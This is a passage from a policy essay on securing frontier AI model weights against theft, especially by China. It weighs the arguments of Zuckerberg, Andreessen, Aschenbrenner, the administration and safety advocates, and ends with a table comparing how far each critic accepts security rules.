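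He then explained that he didn't want the government to intervene. He argued that anyone who takes the comparison with the bomb seriously should want nationalisation, and he expected people to find that absurd and drop the case for closed models. The argument leaves out every option between an unprotected lab and a state-owned one, including RAND's SL3 and SL4. It can also be used to support stronger security. In War on the Rocks (2025), Arnold quoted the Swiss cheese phrase in support of military-grade protection for the most dangerous models.

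Andreessen's firm, a16z, still held this view in April 2026, when its *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* summarised co-founder Ben Horowitz's opinion that "keeping secrets was always a delusion", because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. An employee's nationality isn't evidence of theft, and none of the known cases shows that most Chinese staff would help Beijing.

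Horowitz's claim is stronger for algorithmic secrets than for weights, because engineers can remember algorithmic secrets and take them to a new job. Chinese companies still rely on distillation, which suggests that secrecy has worked for weights so far, at least against companies.

### Publishing and theft

The obvious reply to Zuckerberg is that publishing a model spares a thief the expense of stealing it. By RAND's estimate, a routine operation by a leading state costs up to $10 million and can fail, while downloading an open model costs almost nothing and always works. A Chinese company that sold a stolen Claude would also invite sanctions and lawsuits, so it would have to hide what it had, but it can build openly on a published model.

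Suppose America leads by six months and China has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a new model two months after its completion. If the theft succeeds, the lead falls to two months, because the stolen model is two months old; if it fails, the lead stays at six. The expected lead just after the attempt is four months (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6), or 2.4 months if the theft has a 90 per cent chance of success. If the developer instead publishes the model on the day it is finished, the lead is zero. Publishing therefore gives up more of the lead than secrecy does, unless theft is both certain and immediate.

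Zuckerberg answers that a state that badly wants a model can easily afford ten million dollars to steal it, so publishing saves China very little, while secrecy denies the model to millions of American developers who would never steal it. But theft costs so little partly because security is weak, and companies can improve it. Zuckerberg treated their poor defences in 2024 as fixed. A critic who believed that better defences were possible could accept his description of the labs and conclude that they should improve their security.

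His argument also overlooks thieves other than China. A terrorist group that could never mount a state-sized operation to steal a model's weights can download them once they are released. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who work at a think tank in Brussels, stress that a developer can't undo a release. They also think licences offer little protection, and cite allegations that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it.

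The best case for open weights rests on benefits that have nothing to do with theft. The White House plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world may adopt them as standards. It also notes that companies with sensitive data can run an open model themselves, and that academic researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. Publishing a model that Chinese developers already match brings large benefits of this kind without reducing the American lead, but publishing the newest American model would give up months of that lead.

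Özcan and colleagues propose deciding model by model whether to release weights, with developers publishing them once a careful assessment shows that the risks are manageable. This would also suit critics who stress the race with China if the assessment compared the model with the best Chinese ones. The administration warns about stolen weights, but its plan lets developers choose between open and closed release, so a company could publish the same weights.

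Zuckerberg's position is less extreme than his letter suggests. In its February 2025 framework, Meta accepted the third degree on paper for very dangerous models, but Özcan and colleagues point out that it released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against that framework. On 30 September 2026 Zuckerberg called the White House accord "a significant positive step", which commits him to audits but not to any particular protection for weights.

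### Hawks and companies that want more security

Critics who think the weights can be secured tend to go further. Aschenbrenner goes beyond asking for money and accepts slower research to keep AGI from China. He wants the security ready before the model exists, so he doesn't ask for a pause, but his argument implies one if a company fails to prepare. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher also want the state to take charge. In late November, their *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) called lab security a national-security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

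The Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and the government later paid billions to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee published the chairmen's joint report on 20 November. Its recommendations include sharing information about threats, strengthening defences and penalising illicit extraction from American models. These measures belong to the second degree because they would impose costs on Chinese companies, and some on American ones, without stopping anyone from training a model.

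The newer piece in The Cipher Brief argues for spreading security more widely, because China can win without stealing a frontier model by collecting the messages, calendars and project plans of ordinary American companies. Its writers sell a secure communications platform, which gives them an interest in this conclusion. They are right that such data could help a spy choose which employee to approach. Chinese agencies could use the records of more than 20 million federal employees that hackers took in 2015 in the same way. But an AI company that spent its whole security budget on chat apps would still leave its most valuable file, the model weights, exposed.

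AI companies gave lab security different weight in their lobbying. When the White House invited comments for its 2025 AI plan, Anthropic listed stronger security at AI labs among its main requests, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. In the same summary, OpenAI's five priorities were export controls, copyright, infrastructure, government adoption and overriding state regulation, and Google's were energy, research funding and innovation-friendly rules abroad. Neither list includes lab security, although a short summary could leave out a lesser request.

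By October 2026 leading labs were asking Congress for an exemption from competition law so that they could cooperate against threats, including Chinese theft and distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute. The exemption would cost the government nothing and could help, because a hacking group that fails at one company usually tries another. Companies and politicians focused on the race can easily agree on it because it loosens legal constraints. Amodei has gone much further, calling for regulators who could block training or internal use when the risks are too high. He also wants to keep China behind, so concern about the race is compatible with the third degree.

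### Doubts among safety advocates

Safety advocates mostly welcomed the security passages in the 2025 plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, listed the emphasis on security at frontier labs among the plan's strengths and cited Aschenbrenner's warning about theft by China. Christopher Covino of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, warned that thieves or saboteurs could destroy the value of America's huge spending on AI. Advocates who disagree with the administration about almost every other rule could support it on security, and their support makes it politically easier for officials to spend money on it.

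Some fear that defending safety measures as a way to beat China will strengthen the race, a concern raised in *Against Aschenbrenner*. An official who pays to protect a company's lead will expect the company to use it, and will have less patience with a developer that wants six months for safety tests. Although weight security makes slowing down possible, defending it as a way to beat China may remove the will to do so.

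Presenting the frameworks as competition policy could also lead politicians to keep the parts that protect the lead and drop the others. Tests for help with biological weapons do little to protect the lead if Chinese models have the same ability, and refusing dangerous requests does nothing to protect it. The White House accord is some evidence against this concern, since its signatories committed to checks on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. But the accord is voluntary, and a recent scandal prompted it. Anyone who justified safety tests only by the race would have to give them up whenever they slowed an American company down.

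Secrecy is a more practical worry. The June order classifies the government's tests of cyber abilities, and Arnold would classify the most dangerous models and the methods behind them. If officials extend the argument for protecting the American lead to everything a company knows about its model, they will hide test results and accidents along with the weights. Outsiders would then know even less than they do now, when, according to Özcan and colleagues, they already cannot verify whether developers carry out their frameworks.

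Guarding weights doesn't require this much secrecy. An evaluator can send a model thousands of test questions through the developer's servers without having the weights, and can publish what it finds. Some research does need the weights, such as studying a model's inner workings or checking how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals. Researchers can do part of this work on open models, and developers can let a few researchers work inside their protected systems. Research done this way would be slower and would depend on the company's goodwill, so a law requiring weight security would serve the public better if it also guaranteed access for independent evaluators.

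### How far the critics go

Most critics who stress the race with China accept the aim of the frameworks' security provisions, and many accept spending money on it. Few accept the duty to wait until the required security is in place, without which a framework is only a statement of good intentions.

| Critic | Wants to keep weights from China | Wants spending on it | Accepts a rule to wait until security is adequate |
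|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Yes | Yes, as voluntary help for companies | No general rule; it restricted foreign access to two models in June 2026 |
| David Sacks | Yes | Yes, through the 2025 plan he signed | Unclear for weights; reportedly opposed a 90-day review before release |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Thinks closing models would fail | Backs general controls and audits | Only in Meta's 2025 framework, for critical models and within commercial limits |
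| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Think secrecy doesn't work | No | No |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes, with a leading role for the government | Accepts slower research; wants security ready in advance |

These critics differ more over whether security can work than over how much they fear China. Andreessen and Aschenbrenner both described the labs as wide open to Chinese spies, but Andreessen concluded that secrecy was futile, while Aschenbrenner wanted a government project. Better evidence about what SL4 can stop would therefore probably change more minds than more warnings about China. If independent testers showed that a developer could withstand a routine operation by a leading state, critics like Zuckerberg would lose their main reason for calling closed models pointless.

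The administration's objection to a duty to wait is different, because it already believes that security is worth having. Officials object to mandatory review itself, and they fear losing months to China. A narrow rule could ease much of the fear of delay by covering only models that greatly speed up AI research and requiring the security to be in place before training began. A company that prepared in time would then never have to stop. On mandatory review, the best precedent is the administration's own conduct in June, when it made Anthropic limit foreign access until safeguards were in place. With a published rule, the company would at least have known in advance what those safeguards had to be.
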